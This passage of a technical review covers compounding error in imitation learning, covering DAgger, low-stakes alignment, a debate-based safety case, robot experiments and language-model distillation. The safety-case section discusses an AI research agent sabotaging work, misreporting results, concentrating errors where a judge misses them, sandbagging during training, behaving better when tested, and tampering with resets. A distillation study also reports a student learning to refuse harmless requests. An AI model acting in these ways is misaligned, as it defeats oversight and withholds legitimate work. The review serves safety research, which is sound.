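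The later paper also covers tasks in which the learner must earn reward as well as avoid disaster, in a world with infinitely many states and no restarts. It compares the mentor's reward along the mentor's path with the learner's reward along the learner's path, so the comparison includes all the reward lost after an early ruinous mistake. The average shortfall still approaches zero under similar assumptions. All these guarantees are relative to the mentor. If the mentor is likely to cause a catastrophe, the learner may be too, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is nearly always safe.

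### Low stakes as a condition for aligned AI

Research on AI alignment, which tries to build systems that act as their developers and users intend, also distinguishes mistakes that training can correct from those that are final. Christiano (2021), in *Low-Stakes Alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour over a long time counts. Developers can then train a system on the decisions it actually faces. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses become large.

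His formal version closely resembles the uTε theorem. Let U_t(y) be the expected utility if the system gives output y at step t and an aligned system makes all later decisions. Let ρ be the largest difference that the choice of one output can make to this utility. This is the recovery cost u, with an aligned system in place of the expert. Let k be the delay, in decisions, before training takes a new decision into account. The goal is to come within order

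ρk√T

of the total utility of an aligned system. The argument for this goal replaces aligned decisions with actual ones, one step at a time, as in the proof of DAgger's theorem. The total loss is then the sum of the losses at the separate steps, and an online learning method can make the average of these approach zero.

If ρ = 1 and k = 100, the expression is 100,000 for a million decisions and 1 million for 100 million decisions, so the loss per decision falls from 0.1 to 0.01. But if one decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as the total at stake and the bound guarantees nothing. Christiano says low stakes require, among other things, that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize control from people.

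He proposed the condition to isolate part of the problem and didn't claim that it holds in general. The proof also requires a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, and he argues only informally that something similar holds for them. He also doesn't regard low stakes as safe, because even if every large change had to happen in thousands of small pieces, a situation could gradually get worse if people couldn't understand what the systems were doing.

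A later proposal from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses this condition in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Developers train it through debates, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge, modelled on human judgement, decides who wins. The sketch rests on four claims:

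1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

To support the fourth claim, the developers have the agent work in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and let it send out only something like a research paper. They check the paper through repeated debates and then reset the data centre.

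Buhl and colleagues also give a continuous version of the argument, with a total loss of order

ρk√T + ρε′T

The second term is uTε in different notation. Continued training shrinks the first term relative to T, but not the second, because training can't remove errors that the judge doesn't recognise. With k = 100 and ε′ = 0.001, the second term exceeds the first after 10 billion decisions. Both terms are proportional to ρ, so neither protects against a single irreversible decision.

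### Errors that follow an aim

A low error rate may be less reassuring if a system's aim differs from its developers', because its mistakes need not be random. It could behave well wherever a mistake would be caught and misbehave where the judge would miss it. The uTε theorem still holds for such a policy, because u is an upper bound on the damage from any one mistake. But ε must be the true error rate on the states the policy meets in use. If the judge misses errors, or the system behaves better when it can tell it is being tested, the measured rate is too low.

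Buhl and colleagues treat irreversible mistakes as the main threat to their fourth claim. They therefore assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible, and argue that sabotage would still need at least Z bad actions in one run to succeed. Whether a low error rate prevents this depends on how the errors are spread. Suppose each run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.001 and Z is 5. If errors are independent, about 4 runs in 1,000 contain five or more. A system that concentrates its errors could make five in each of 200 runs and none in the other 800, with the same average rate.

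The error limit therefore has to hold within each run. Fast enough retraining should help with errors the judge can see. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for runs to coordinate, but Buhl and colleagues note that the system might interfere with the reset, or copies of it might coordinate without communicating because they are the same underlying system.

The first claim has a similar weakness. During training, a system could avoid trying certain strong arguments so that training never reinforces them, and the best play it shows would then fall short of what it can do. The sketch needs evidence that this isn't happening, but says that no one yet knows how to get that evidence robustly. It concludes that the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a review of the foundations of such safety cases, reports that none of the alignment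 safety-case research it lists has had formal peer review.

When stakes are high, the third and fourth claims both fail, because one bad action can do the damage before any retraining. Buhl and colleagues suggest holding debates about candidate actions before the system carries one out, much as a person might ask a mentor before acting. This could prevent many irreversible errors, but they don't expect it to repair the fourth claim completely, and an action that deceives the judge would still pass.

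## Experiments in games, simulators and robots

Most tests of compounding error take place in games and simulators, because a learner there can drive off a cliff and start again a second later. In the best-known tests, published in 2011 with the proof of DAgger's guarantee, Ross and colleagues compared DAgger with plain behavioral cloning and earlier interactive methods on two video games and a handwriting task.

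### The 2011 tests of DAgger

The test used the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. When the kart falls off, the game puts it back in the middle of the track. A person recorded the demonstrations with a joystick. The learner received the screen image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels and computed its steering as a weighted sum of the pixels' colour values. The kart moved at a fixed speed, so steering was the only action.

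For cloning, the person drove every training lap. For DAgger, the person drove the first lap, and the latest policy drove each of the other 19 while the person supplied the correct steering for every image. For SMILe, the current mixture of the person and earlier policies drove. Each lap added about 1,000 labelled images.

Cloning did not improve with more laps. Ross and colleagues explain that the person's laps were nearly all alike, so extra laps did not help the learner recover from its mistakes. After 20 rounds, SMILe's policy still fell about twice per lap. DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

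A weighted sum of pixels can hardly reproduce a human driver's behavior, so this problem was almost certainly misspecified. In Spencer and colleagues' three regimes, unlimited recordings are sure to remove cloning's extra cost only if the learner can represent the expert, so interaction had more room to help here than it would in a realizable problem. The test was also narrow, since it reported only falls on a single track.

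In Super Mario Bros., Mario crosses a stage, jumping over gaps and avoiding enemies. At each step, the learner chose which of four buttons to press, using four linear classifiers with 27,152 yes-or-no inputs describing the last few images, the last six actions and Mario's condition. The expert was a planning program that could simulate the consequences of its actions exactly. Each round added 5,000 labelled examples, or about 33 complete stages. The score was the average distance Mario covered within a 60-second limit on random stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

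Cloning also stopped improving in the Mario experiment. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the recordings never showed Mario standing right against one. The clone often got stuck in that position. The interactive methods encountered this situation during training and learned to get out of it.

Ross and colleagues also varied how much the expert drove during DAgger's training:

- If the learner drove alone from the second round on, it covered 2,980 units.
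- If the expert's share of the decisions halved each round, it covered 3,030. A possible reason is that the expert freed Mario when he got stuck, so the early rounds recorded more varied states.
- If the expert's share fell by only a tenth each round, learning was much slower, and the score was still rising after 20 rounds.

The first two results differ by less than 2 per cent, so the choice hardly mattered. DAgger also beat SMILe and every tested setting of SEARN, the older sequence-prediction method. But the best policy covered only about 70 per cent of an average stage. The expert used information that the learner never had, and relabelling cannot supply it. Some of the remaining gap is therefore probably ε_N, the term in DAgger's guarantee for the lowest error any single policy in the class can reach on the visited states.

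The gains were smaller in the handwriting task. A program read images of words letter by letter, and it could use its guess for one letter as an input for the next. The dataset had about 6,600 words and 52,000 letters, and Ross and colleagues trained on nine-tenths of it and tested on the rest, rotating the parts. Only the program's information about the previous letter changed between these conditions:

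| Previous letter during training | Letters correct in testing |
|---|---|
| None, each letter read separately | 82% |
| The correct letter | 83.6% |
| The program's own guess, with DAgger | 85.5% |

Using the previous letter raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, and training on the program's own guesses added another 1.9, removing about one in nine of the remaining errors. Errors had little chance to compound here, because an average word has only eight letters and the image of the current letter doesn't depend on earlier guesses. Ross and colleagues use this independence to explain why SEARN with its largest step size, which was unstable in Mario, did about as well as DAgger on handwriting.

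### Cloning on longer and longer tasks

The 2011 tests show that cloning can fail, but they did not vary the task length T, so they can't show how the drop in performance grows with it. Foster and colleagues trained an expert by reinforcement learning, recorded its runs, and cloned it with the log loss for several task lengths and numbers of recordings. One task was Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot that must keep walking, and the other was BeamRider, an Atari shooting game.

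The rewards were rescaled so that the total had the same range at every horizon. Without this, a policy that loses 2 per cent of the available reward would lose ten times as much in absolute terms on a task ten times as long. Under the older analysis, the rescaled loss would still grow in proportion to the horizon T, whereas under the log-loss bound it would stay flat.

On Walker2d, the rescaled loss did not depend on the horizon. On BeamRider, it fell slightly as the horizon grew, perhaps because a longer recording gives a policy shared across time steps more labelled states. Both results agree with the bound that drops the extra factor of T. The experiment also met that bound's main conditions, since one policy handled all time steps and the learner's class contained the expert. The expert was a trained network, which is probably more consistent than a person, so the test gives little evidence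 about cloning from human demonstrations.

Simchowitz and colleagues tested a much less favourable case. They simulated the stable system from their exponential lower bound, in which the recordings don't show how the expert would correct a deviation in one direction. The expert keeps the state at exactly zero in that direction, and the score was the largest deviation from zero so far. They compared three kinds of learned policy:

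- an ordinary neural network trained on squared error, which is plain behaviour cloning for continuous actions;
- a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it into an action in several steps, so that the randomness in its actions can vary with the state;
- a diffusion policy that carries out chunks of 4 or 8 actions before looking again.

The plain clone's error kept growing as it drifted away. The diffusion policy did better, and chunking improved the result further. Two controls, one sending no commands and the other sending random ones, deviated more at first, but their deviations did not accumulate, and both ended up doing better than every learned policy. Sending no commands works on this measure because the system is stable by itself, but it would not count as imitation, since the expert's other movements would be missing.

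The flat curves in BeamRider are compatible with the clone's drift in the constructed system. BeamRider has few possible actions, so a clone can match the expert exactly nearly all the time, and the log-loss bound applies. In the constructed system the actions are continuous, so an exact match is practically impossible and the bound does not limit the clone's error.

That explanation doesn't apply to Walker2d, whose actions are also continuous. The difference more likely comes from the recordings. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out. A walking robot wobbles, so its recordings probably contain many small deviations followed by corrections, while those of the constructed system contain none in the direction that matters. A lower bound also requires only one bad task, which Walker2d need not resemble.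 The choice of loss function is a less likely explanation, because the lower bound holds for any training method that returns a simple policy.

### When the learner sees less than the expert

The kart and Mario learners could not reproduce their experts, while Foster and colleagues' clones could. Error may therefore grow with the horizon because of misspecification rather than a shortage of recordings. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) investigated the cause in simulated locomotion. The expert saw the robot's full state, but the learner saw only the three most recent camera images. A camera can miss a limb behind the body, and a single image doesn't show speed.

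Song and colleagues trained learners by cloning and by DAgger to control a running two-legged walker, a walking dog and a walking humanoid. They used horizons between 50 and 450 steps, with five runs for each combination. They rescaled the rewards as Foster and colleagues had, and also divided by the learner's average error in predicting actions. They took any remaining growth with the horizon as a sign of compounding.

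Cloning depended strongly on the horizon, and DAgger less so. Song and colleagues contrast this with the flat curves that Foster and colleagues found on similar tasks. They suggest that misspecification may be the more fundamental source of horizon dependence in cloning.

A calculation with discrete actions shows why this is plausible. If the missing information leaves the learner with a 0.1 per cent chance of error at each step, however many recordings it has, the chance of at least one error is about 5 per cent in 50 steps and 36 per cent in 450. When a shared policy class contains the expert, the recordings limit the chance of any error in a whole run, and that limit does not grow with the run's length.

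Misspecification is a good explanation but not yet an established one, because the evidence for it is indirect. It comes from comparing two studies that differ in more than what the learner could see. Song and colleagues trained on squared error and Foster and colleagues on the log loss, and the tasks were similar but not the same. A cleaner test would train the same learner on the same task twice, once with the full state and once with images only.

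In the same experiments, DAgger reached the best final score on all three tasks and converged faster than reinforcement learning from images when the simulators had no randomness of their own. Cloning was competitive on the walker but fell behind on the dog and the humanoid. Song and colleagues then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 to every motor command, and reinforcement learning overtook DAgger as the noise increased. Giving the learner more past images sometimes helped reinforcement learning but did not help DAgger.

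Without noise, earlier images help the learner estimate the robot's current state. Random disturbances make those images less informative, so the learner can't always infer which state the expert is reacting to, but DAgger still penalises it for disagreeing with the expert. Reinforcement learning can instead search for behaviour that suits the learner's limited view.

One remedy is to choose an expert that is easier to copy. Song and colleagues trained experts at five noise levels from 0.1 to 0.5 and used DAgger to copy each in an environment with a noise level of 0.2. Some experts trained with more noise produced better learners than the expert trained at 0.2, by a wide margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. The proposed reason is that such experts react similarly to similar states, so confusing two similar states does less harm. In terms of DAgger's bound, J(π*) + uTε_N, a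 somewhat worse expert can be worth accepting if it lowers ε_N. The advantage of experts trained with more noise disappeared when the real environment had no noise.

### The price of expert labels

Li and Zhang tested their claim that interactive learning needs less expert labelling than cloning when the labelling is measured in states rather than whole runs. They used four locomotion tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo: Hopper, Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2D. Every run lasted 1,000 steps, and the experts were trained neural networks. Cloning received the expert's states in the order they occurred, one run after another. Stagger, their variant of DAgger, received one labelled state from each new run of its latest policy.

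When a requested label cost the same as a demonstrated one, Stagger's results were better and more stable than cloning's over ten repetitions. The gains were largest on the harder tasks and smaller on Ant and Hopper. Even with half as many labels, Stagger matched or beat cloning on several tasks. Li and Zhang conclude that interaction is worthwhile when a requested label costs only modestly more than a demonstrated one, and give the example of a label costing three times as much on Walker2D.

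This break-even point is probably well below what the bounds suggest. If every step had a reward between 0 and 1 and the recovery cost were 10, Stagger would have the better guarantee up to a ratio of 100. Cloning evidently does much better on these tasks than its worst case, which fits the weak horizon dependence Foster and colleagues found in MuJoCo.

Li and Zhang also tested Warm-Stagger, which starts from demonstrations and adds requested labels. The total budget was 400 labels for Hopper and Ant and 1,200 for the other two tasks, with an eighth, a quarter or half of it used for demonstrations. When both kinds of label counted equally toward the budget, the mixture did about as well as Stagger, and better on Ant. When requested labels counted twice as much, a suitable mixture did best on all four tasks, though the best split had to be found by trial.

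With 400 labels, cloning trained on less than half of one 1,000-step demonstration, while Stagger's labels came from 400 different runs. Part of Stagger's advantage may come from this more varied data rather than from learning to recover. The comparison also did not count simulation steps. Stagger's runs took up to 400,000 of them, which would be a lot to collect on a physical robot. The experts were programs, and nobody measured how long a person takes to label a state, so the ratio of labeling effort was an assumption.

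The mixture had a clearer advantage in a simulation of the cliff-edge example, which Li and Zhang designed to favour it. The edge had 200 states, the safe slope had 1,000, and each run lasted 100 steps. Cloning improved slowly even after the recordings covered 80 per cent of the slope, and Stagger was slow to cover the edge. With 800 demonstrated states, or eight full runs, Warm-Stagger needed far fewer labels than either method, but with only 200 demonstrated states it still had to learn much of the edge first.

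### Why robots act several times before looking again

Designers often justify action chunking in robots as a way to limit compounding errors. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* tests this explanation against another, that chunking makes up for the robot's short memory.

Human demonstrators base their actions on information that the robot's latest images don't show. A person may pause before gripping an object and start again after a moment, but a policy that receives only two images has no record of how long it has been waiting. If it chooses a new action at every step, it may wait indefinitely. Executing a chunk of actions before choosing again gets it through the pause.

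The main test was a simulated assembly task in which an arm picks up a table leg and screws it into the table top. All policies were diffusion policies that saw two images and predicted 15 actions, and the experimenters varied how many of these the robot carried out before predicting again, from 1 to 15. With human demonstrations, success rose at first and then fell as the number increased. With a scripted expert that reacted only to what the policy could see, success was highest when the robot carried out one action at a time. When the experimenters gave the script human habits, such as hidden plans, delays of up to 16 steps and repeated alignment movements, success again rose and then fell. Replacing human demonstrators with memoryless experts had a similar effect in simulated block pushing, gear insertion and kitchen chores.

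The failures look different from ordinary compounding error. The arm hovers over the table leg and repeatedly approaches it correctly but never grips it. This can happen even in states that the demonstrations cover, because the correct action depends on the past, which the policy doesn't receive as input.

To test compounding error directly, the experimenters varied the number of demonstrations from 100 to 1,000, since more data should cover more of the states that the learner reaches. With 100 demonstrations from the memoryless expert, carrying out four actions worked best, which fits the compounding-error explanation. From 200 demonstrations on, more data moved the best number of actions only slightly towards one.

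Second, they used HG-DAgger, in which training adds only the stretches where a person has taken over. Any drift before the takeover gets no label. The experimenters used a semi-automatic version:

1. Run the current policy and keep the runs that fail.
2. Have a person mark the moment in each failed run when an expert should have stepped in.
3. Reset the simulator to that moment and record the expert's correction from there.
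4. Continue training the policy with 40 such corrections, and repeat the whole procedure twice more.

The policies started from 200 demonstrations and then received 120 corrections. If action chunks helped mainly by limiting compounding error, the corrections should have been most helpful to policies that observe after every action. The best number of actions between observations fell slightly for the memoryless expert and did not change noticeably for the expert with memory. HG-DAgger fixed missed insertions and failures to screw in the leg, but the repeated alignment movements remained, possibly because the corrections contained the same hidden habits as the demonstrations.

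So compounding error occurred in this task but affected the best chunk length less than the demonstrator's memory did. The experimenters ran these two interventions on only one task, although they expect the result to carry over to others. Zhang and colleagues, who proved that chunking can stop exponential error growth, had found that long chunks still helped with a memoryless expert in a difficult tool-hanging task. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* attributes this to a small dataset, or to an expert that succeeded only about 70 per cent of the time. If training keeps only the successful runs, the data can look as though it came from an expert with memory. Neither explanation has been tested directly yet.

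If policies need action chunks because they lack memory, showing them more past images should remove that need, and in simulation it did. With 200 human demonstrations of the table task, a policy that saw 2 images did best carrying out 6 actions at a time, while one that saw 16 or 20 images did best with 1 or 2. With 1,000 scripted demonstrations, a long memory raised the best success rate modestly, from 90.6 per cent with two images to 93.2 per cent.

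The experimenters also used two robot arms for two physical tasks, tipping exactly one pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a bag barely larger than the slip. They trained on 516 human demonstrations for the pill task and 540 for the paper task, and tested each setting 20 times.

| Images seen | Actions carried out | One pill | Paper slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 60% |
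| 2 | 8 | 75% | 80% |
| 8 | 2 | 90% | 85% |
| 8 | 8 | 60% | 55% |

Long chunks helped policies that saw 2 images and hurt those that saw 8, as the explanation predicts. There is less evidence that the longer memory makes robots perform better. On the paper slip task, the difference between 85 and 80 per cent is one trial in 20, and the confidence intervals overlap widely for both tasks. Increasing the history to 12 images lowered the best scores to 75 per cent, probably because longer histories need more training data.

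### How an injected error grows

Goyal measured compounding itself, which none of these robot tests does. In twelve simulated manipulation tasks, Goyal added a small error to one action, matched in size to a trained policy's typical error, and followed what happened afterwards. In one version, the simulator then replayed the remaining recorded actions unchanged. In the other, the policy chose each remaining action from a new observation.

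Goyal compared each disturbed run with an undisturbed one and estimated how fast the distance between them grew or shrank. He called a state stable if the distance at least halved over the measuring window, unstable if it at least doubled, and undecided otherwise or if the estimate was too noisy. These are some of the results for replayed human or generated demonstrations, as percentages of the tested states:

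| Task | Stable, 24 steps | Unstable, 24 steps | Stable, 8 steps | Unstable, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.0 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 69.7 |
| Tool hanging | 1.4 | 31.3 | 1.2 | 65.6 |
| Coffee | 5.5 | 18.4 | 5.2 | 42.0 |
| Turning on a tap | 1.0 | 6.7 | 1.3 | 84.5 |

Stable states were rare in every task, making up at most about 6 per cent of states in the demonstrations for either window. This fits poorly with the theory of chunking, which assumes that the system shrinks errors while the robot acts without new observations. The share of unstable states depended heavily on the window, because the distance typically jumped in the first few steps and then levelled off, so a short window captured mostly the jump.

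The levelling off also matters for the exponential lower bound, where errors keep multiplying until they reach a ceiling. In the tool-hanging demonstrations, the median growth rate over 24 steps was 2.6 per cent per step, not quite enough to double an error. A single small error therefore seems to do limited damage in these tasks. But a learned policy keeps making new errors, and Goyal's method adds only one, so it can't show how they accumulate.

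Having the policy observe again at every step did not reliably help. It often removed clear error growth but hardly ever turned growth into shrinkage, and each task had only 3 to 88 clearly stable states with the policy in control. Goyal concludes that policies should train on disturbed states and the corrections that follow, as in DART, because imitation alone doesn't reliably teach recovery. The measurements make this plausible, but he did not train such a policy to test this.

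His measure also differs from task success. A hand that stays 5 millimetres to one side for a whole run counts as undecided. This offset is harmless while the hand crosses open space but can ruin an insertion. If the robot's commands are relative movements, one wrong command would produce this kind of constant offset even in a well-behaved system, so a large undecided share does not necessarily indicate a problem. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, covers only simulated tasks, and disturbs only the position of the hand.

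Goyal also trained a network to predict from camera images and the robot's joint readings whether an error would grow or shrink during a replay. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.63 and 0.94, depending on the task. It was much worse at predicting how fast the error would grow. A robot might use such a forecast to decide when to look again, but Goyal has not yet tested whether this would raise its success rate.

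## Experiments and measurements with language models

Language models learn from demonstrations in the form of text. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning* (Lin, Wohlwend and colleagues, 2020) treats text generation as a task with T steps. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition rule adds that token to the end of the text. The model trains on text that somebody else wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

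The recovery cost u varies a lot between kinds of text. If a model makes a mistake in a long calculation, it can write that the last line was wrong and redo it in a few dozen tokens. But if it closes a list too early in a data file, it can't delete the bracket, and the program that uses the file will miss the remaining items.

### Success as a power of length

A popular argument holds that long texts are bound to go wrong. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), which disputes the argument, credits it to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, among others. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a text of 100 tokens is free of errors with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. For 1,000 tokens the probability is about 1 in 23,000. In general it is

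(1 − e)ⁿ

for n tokens with an error rate of e. The formula assumes that e is the same at every token and that errors are independent of one another. Anyone who takes it as the chance of a good answer also assumes that one error ruins the text and that nothing later repairs it.

The formula (1 − e)^n gives the chance of completing n steps without an error when each step has an independent error probability e. It doesn't depend on exposure bias, and it would hold even for a model that was always given correct text to continue. A pupil who answers 100 unrelated questions, with a 1 per cent chance of a slip on each, has a 37 per cent chance of a perfect paper. The expected number of slips is 1, the sum of the per-question error probabilities, so the errors have not compounded.

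A language model's error rate isn't constant. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) compared the error of two GPT-2 models (early language models from OpenAI) on whole sentences with the sum of their average per-token errors. As sentences got longer, the error on whole sentences grew faster than this sum. The models only assigned probabilities to given sentences, so their own earlier mistakes can't be the reason. Longer sentences are typically rarer, and the models were worse on rare sentences.

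*Beyond Exponential Decay* makes a different objection: grammar and context almost settle most tokens, and only a few key tokens carry a real risk. With k key tokens, its formula is

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

If a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens with an error rate of 1 per cent, and the rest have a rate of 1 in 100,000, the answer is correct 81 per cent of the time. A uniform rate with the same average, about 1 in 4,800, also gives 81 per cent. Uneven error rates alone therefore don't make long texts more reliable. They help when the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, which is plausible for an essay and less so for a long multiplication.

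*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) applies the formula, which assumes that errors are independent, to puzzles in which a model writes out every move. At an error rate of 5 per cent per move, the formula gives a 50-move solution about an 8 per cent chance of success. The paper wrongly treats such figures as upper bounds, on the grounds that if one error makes the next more likely, the success rate can only fall. What happens after the first error has no effect on the chance of making none, and for a given average error rate, more solutions are error-free when errors cluster. For example, if 5 per cent of attempts are wrong at every move and the rest are perfect, 95 per cent succeed.

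A model's ability to correct its own errors matters most in long texts. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) rules out such correction by assuming that extending an output and the correct answer never brings the two closer together. For code, the paper suggests measuring the distance between them by the number of failed tests, but the assumption looks doubtful there, because a model can append a corrected version of a faulty function and the tests will pass. *Beyond Exponential Decay* calls such corrections routine. If a model goes wrong with probability 0.01 per step and recovers with probability 0.1 per step, the chance that it is wrong at the end levels off at 0.01/0.11, or about 9 per cent, as the text gets longer.

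Still, a model's own errors can make its later tokens worse. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) tested models such as Mistral-7B on problems where the last digit of the answer doesn't depend on the other digits. The models were more accurate and more confident about the last digit when the earlier digits in the context were correct than when they were wrong. This comparison comes closer to measuring compounding than the (1 − e)ⁿ formula does, because it changes only the text that the model continues.

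### Closing brackets in the right order

Foster and colleagues tested text generation with strings of round, square and curly brackets. The model gets the beginning of a string and must finish it with exactly T more symbols, so that every bracket closes in the right order. The expert was a small GPT-2 network trained from scratch. They then trained a student with the same architecture, starting from new random weights, using the log loss on strings the expert had generated. A string scored 1 if it was valid and 0 otherwise.

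With a fixed number of training strings, the student fell further behind the expert as the completion length T grew. This is compatible with the log-loss bound if longer completions need a more complex network, as Foster and colleagues argue. Their rough measure of complexity, the logarithm of the product of the norms of the expert's weight matrices, also grew with T. In a toy driving task, both this measure and the gap between student and expert grew much less.

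Two quantities that both rise with length are weak evidence that one causes the other. The bracket results also fit poorly with the claim in the paper's introduction that the imitator's performance is largely independent of the horizon. The experiment was unlikely to reveal quadratic growth because the only score comes at the end, which limits the shortfall to Tε. No student was trained on its own strings, so the results don't show how much exposure bias contributed.

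### A teacher that scores the student's text

Developers often train a small language model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The process is called distillation. In the older form, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to predict their tokens, which Lin and colleagues identify as behaviour cloning. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers, and the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token at every point in the student's text. The student then adjusts its probabilities towards the teacher's. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, write the token-level loss as

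L(θ) = E[D₁ + D₂ + … + D_T], with the text drawn from the student

where D_t measures how far the student's probabilities for token t are from the teacher's, given the prompt and the student's first t − 1 tokens. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged either over the tokens the teacher would choose (forward KL) or over those the student would choose (reverse KL).

On-policy distillation closely resembles DAgger, with the teacher in the expert's place. As in DAgger, training treats the student's text as fixed while computing each update. But on-policy distillation usually takes one small step on a fresh batch and then discards it, whereas DAgger keeps all its data. Lin and colleagues chose this for speed and point out that it amounts to online gradient descent, which has comparable guarantees if the loss is strongly convex.

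A teacher model can label every token of any text, but its labels may be poor on a student's flawed text. Lin and colleagues tested this in 2020 on German-to-English translation, using BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. The small student scored 28.6 alone and the teacher 33.8. When the teacher completed translations that the student had begun, the score was 31.4, so the teacher could make up part of the student's shortfall. Students then trained partly on their own output beat students trained only on the teacher's translations.

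Agarwal and colleagues (2024) and Gu and colleagues (2024) applied on-policy distillation to larger language models, and according to Strauss and colleagues, both got better results than training on the teacher's text. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026), technical reports on Qwen3, MiMo, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 all describe using it in some way.

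Strauss and colleagues also examine a version whose loss compares the probabilities of whole texts. Because this loss accounts for how the student's choices affect later text, the student can improve its score by steering towards easy states, an incentive that Krueger and colleagues warned about. The student comes to favour tokens after which it and the teacher already agree, even tokens the teacher would rarely choose. In one experiment the teacher refused 17.5 per cent of a set of harmless requests, and the student learned to refuse nearly all of them. Students trained with the token-level loss did not have this problem.

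### Errors that pass from teacher to student

A student can satisfy every guarantee for imitation and still copy the teacher's mistakes. In *ErrOPD* (May 2026), Li, Jiang and colleagues measured when this happens. They trained teachers from four model families to leave out the last item of an eight-item list in about a fifth of their answers, a mistake the students almost never made. They then distilled each teacher into a student for 42 steps, varying only the direction of the divergence between runs.

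Forward KL raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points. Reverse KL raised it by less than 0.05 points. The mathematics of the two losses explains much of this. If the teacher ends the list early with probability q and the student with probability p, the pull on the student's log-odds is proportional to

- q − p under forward KL;
- p(1 − p) × (logit q − logit p) under reverse KL, where logit p is ln(p/(1 − p)).

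With q = 0.2 and p = 0.0007, the gradient under forward KL is about 50 times as large as under reverse KL. Both losses have their minimum where p equals q, but reverse KL barely changes the probability of a choice that the student rarely makes. Li and colleagues checked this explanation by scaling up the reverse-KL gradient at this one decision to the size it has under forward KL. The students then learned the error in both model pairs tested.

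Reverse KL therefore delays such errors but doesn't reliably prevent them. When training lasted 210 steps, three of eight runs with a Qwen3 student reached the teacher's error rate. Qwen3 students that already made the mistake in only 0.11 per cent of answers learned it within 42 steps. A routine check can also miss the mistake, because the Qwen3 students made it only when they sampled their answers at random, not when they always chose the most probable token.

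These are the teacher's errors, which a student learns to repeat at one decision. They provide little evidence about whether the student's own errors accumulate. Reverse KL's weak pull on rare choices is relevant to accumulation, though, because if a student almost never writes the correction that a teacher would write after a mistake, reverse KL will be slow to teach it.

### When the teacher takes over

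Developers also use on-policy distillation to train agents, which carry out tasks over many turns, such as searching a shop for a product. Several methods from 2026 are based on the assumption that the student's early mistakes lead it into situations where even the teacher's scores are unreliable, so they shorten the student's runs or let the teacher take some of the turns. Zhao and Yu tested this assumption in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (October 2026). They had an untrained 4-billion-parameter student work on tasks in three simulated environments, and picked out the turns, from the fifth onward, where it disagreed most with a 9-billion-parameter teacher. The teacher then took over eight times from each of these states.

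The teacher's success rates from the start, in the last column, come from a separate set of test tasks:

| Environment | Student carries on | Teacher takes over | Teacher from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 39.9% | 44.2% | 63.1% |
| WebShop (shopping) | 6.1% | 10.2% | 33.5% |
| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 18.6% | 27.5% | 32.0% |

Zhao and Yu conclude that the student had not drifted into states the teacher couldn't handle. The teacher finished more often than the student from the same states in all three environments, but the gains were modest, and nine in ten takeovers in WebShop failed. Takeovers rescued 45 per cent of the states from which the student went on to fail in ALFWorld and 52 per cent in ScienceWorld. If a single success in eight attempts counts as a rescue, a success rate of only 7 to 9 per cent per attempt would produce these figures.

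The last column suggests that the student's drift did damage, at least in ALFWorld and WebShop. But the comparison isn't clean. The tasks differ, a late takeover leaves fewer turns, and the easiest tasks drop out because only unfinished runs reach a fifth turn. The study does provide evidence against the narrower claim that the teacher cannot recover from these states, since many of them appear recoverable, though many others do not.

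Zhao and Yu attribute the problem to the scoring instead. The teacher rates one token at a time, without information about how the run will end, so it rates another look around the room or another search as reasonable each time. The student learns to delay and runs out of turns. After ordinary on-policy distillation, this happened in about a third of test runs in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld and in more than half in WebShop. When the teacher could see one of its own successful takeovers, it gave the student's hesitant words noticeably lower probabilities.

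Their remedy trains the teacher to give these better-informed scores without seeing the takeover, then runs on-policy distillation as usual. It beat the best of three competing methods in all 12 combinations of teacher, student and environment, by 12.8 percentage points on average, though each combination had only one training run. The method resembles AggreVaTe, which also learns from runs that the expert finishes.

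### Failure rates of agents on long tasks

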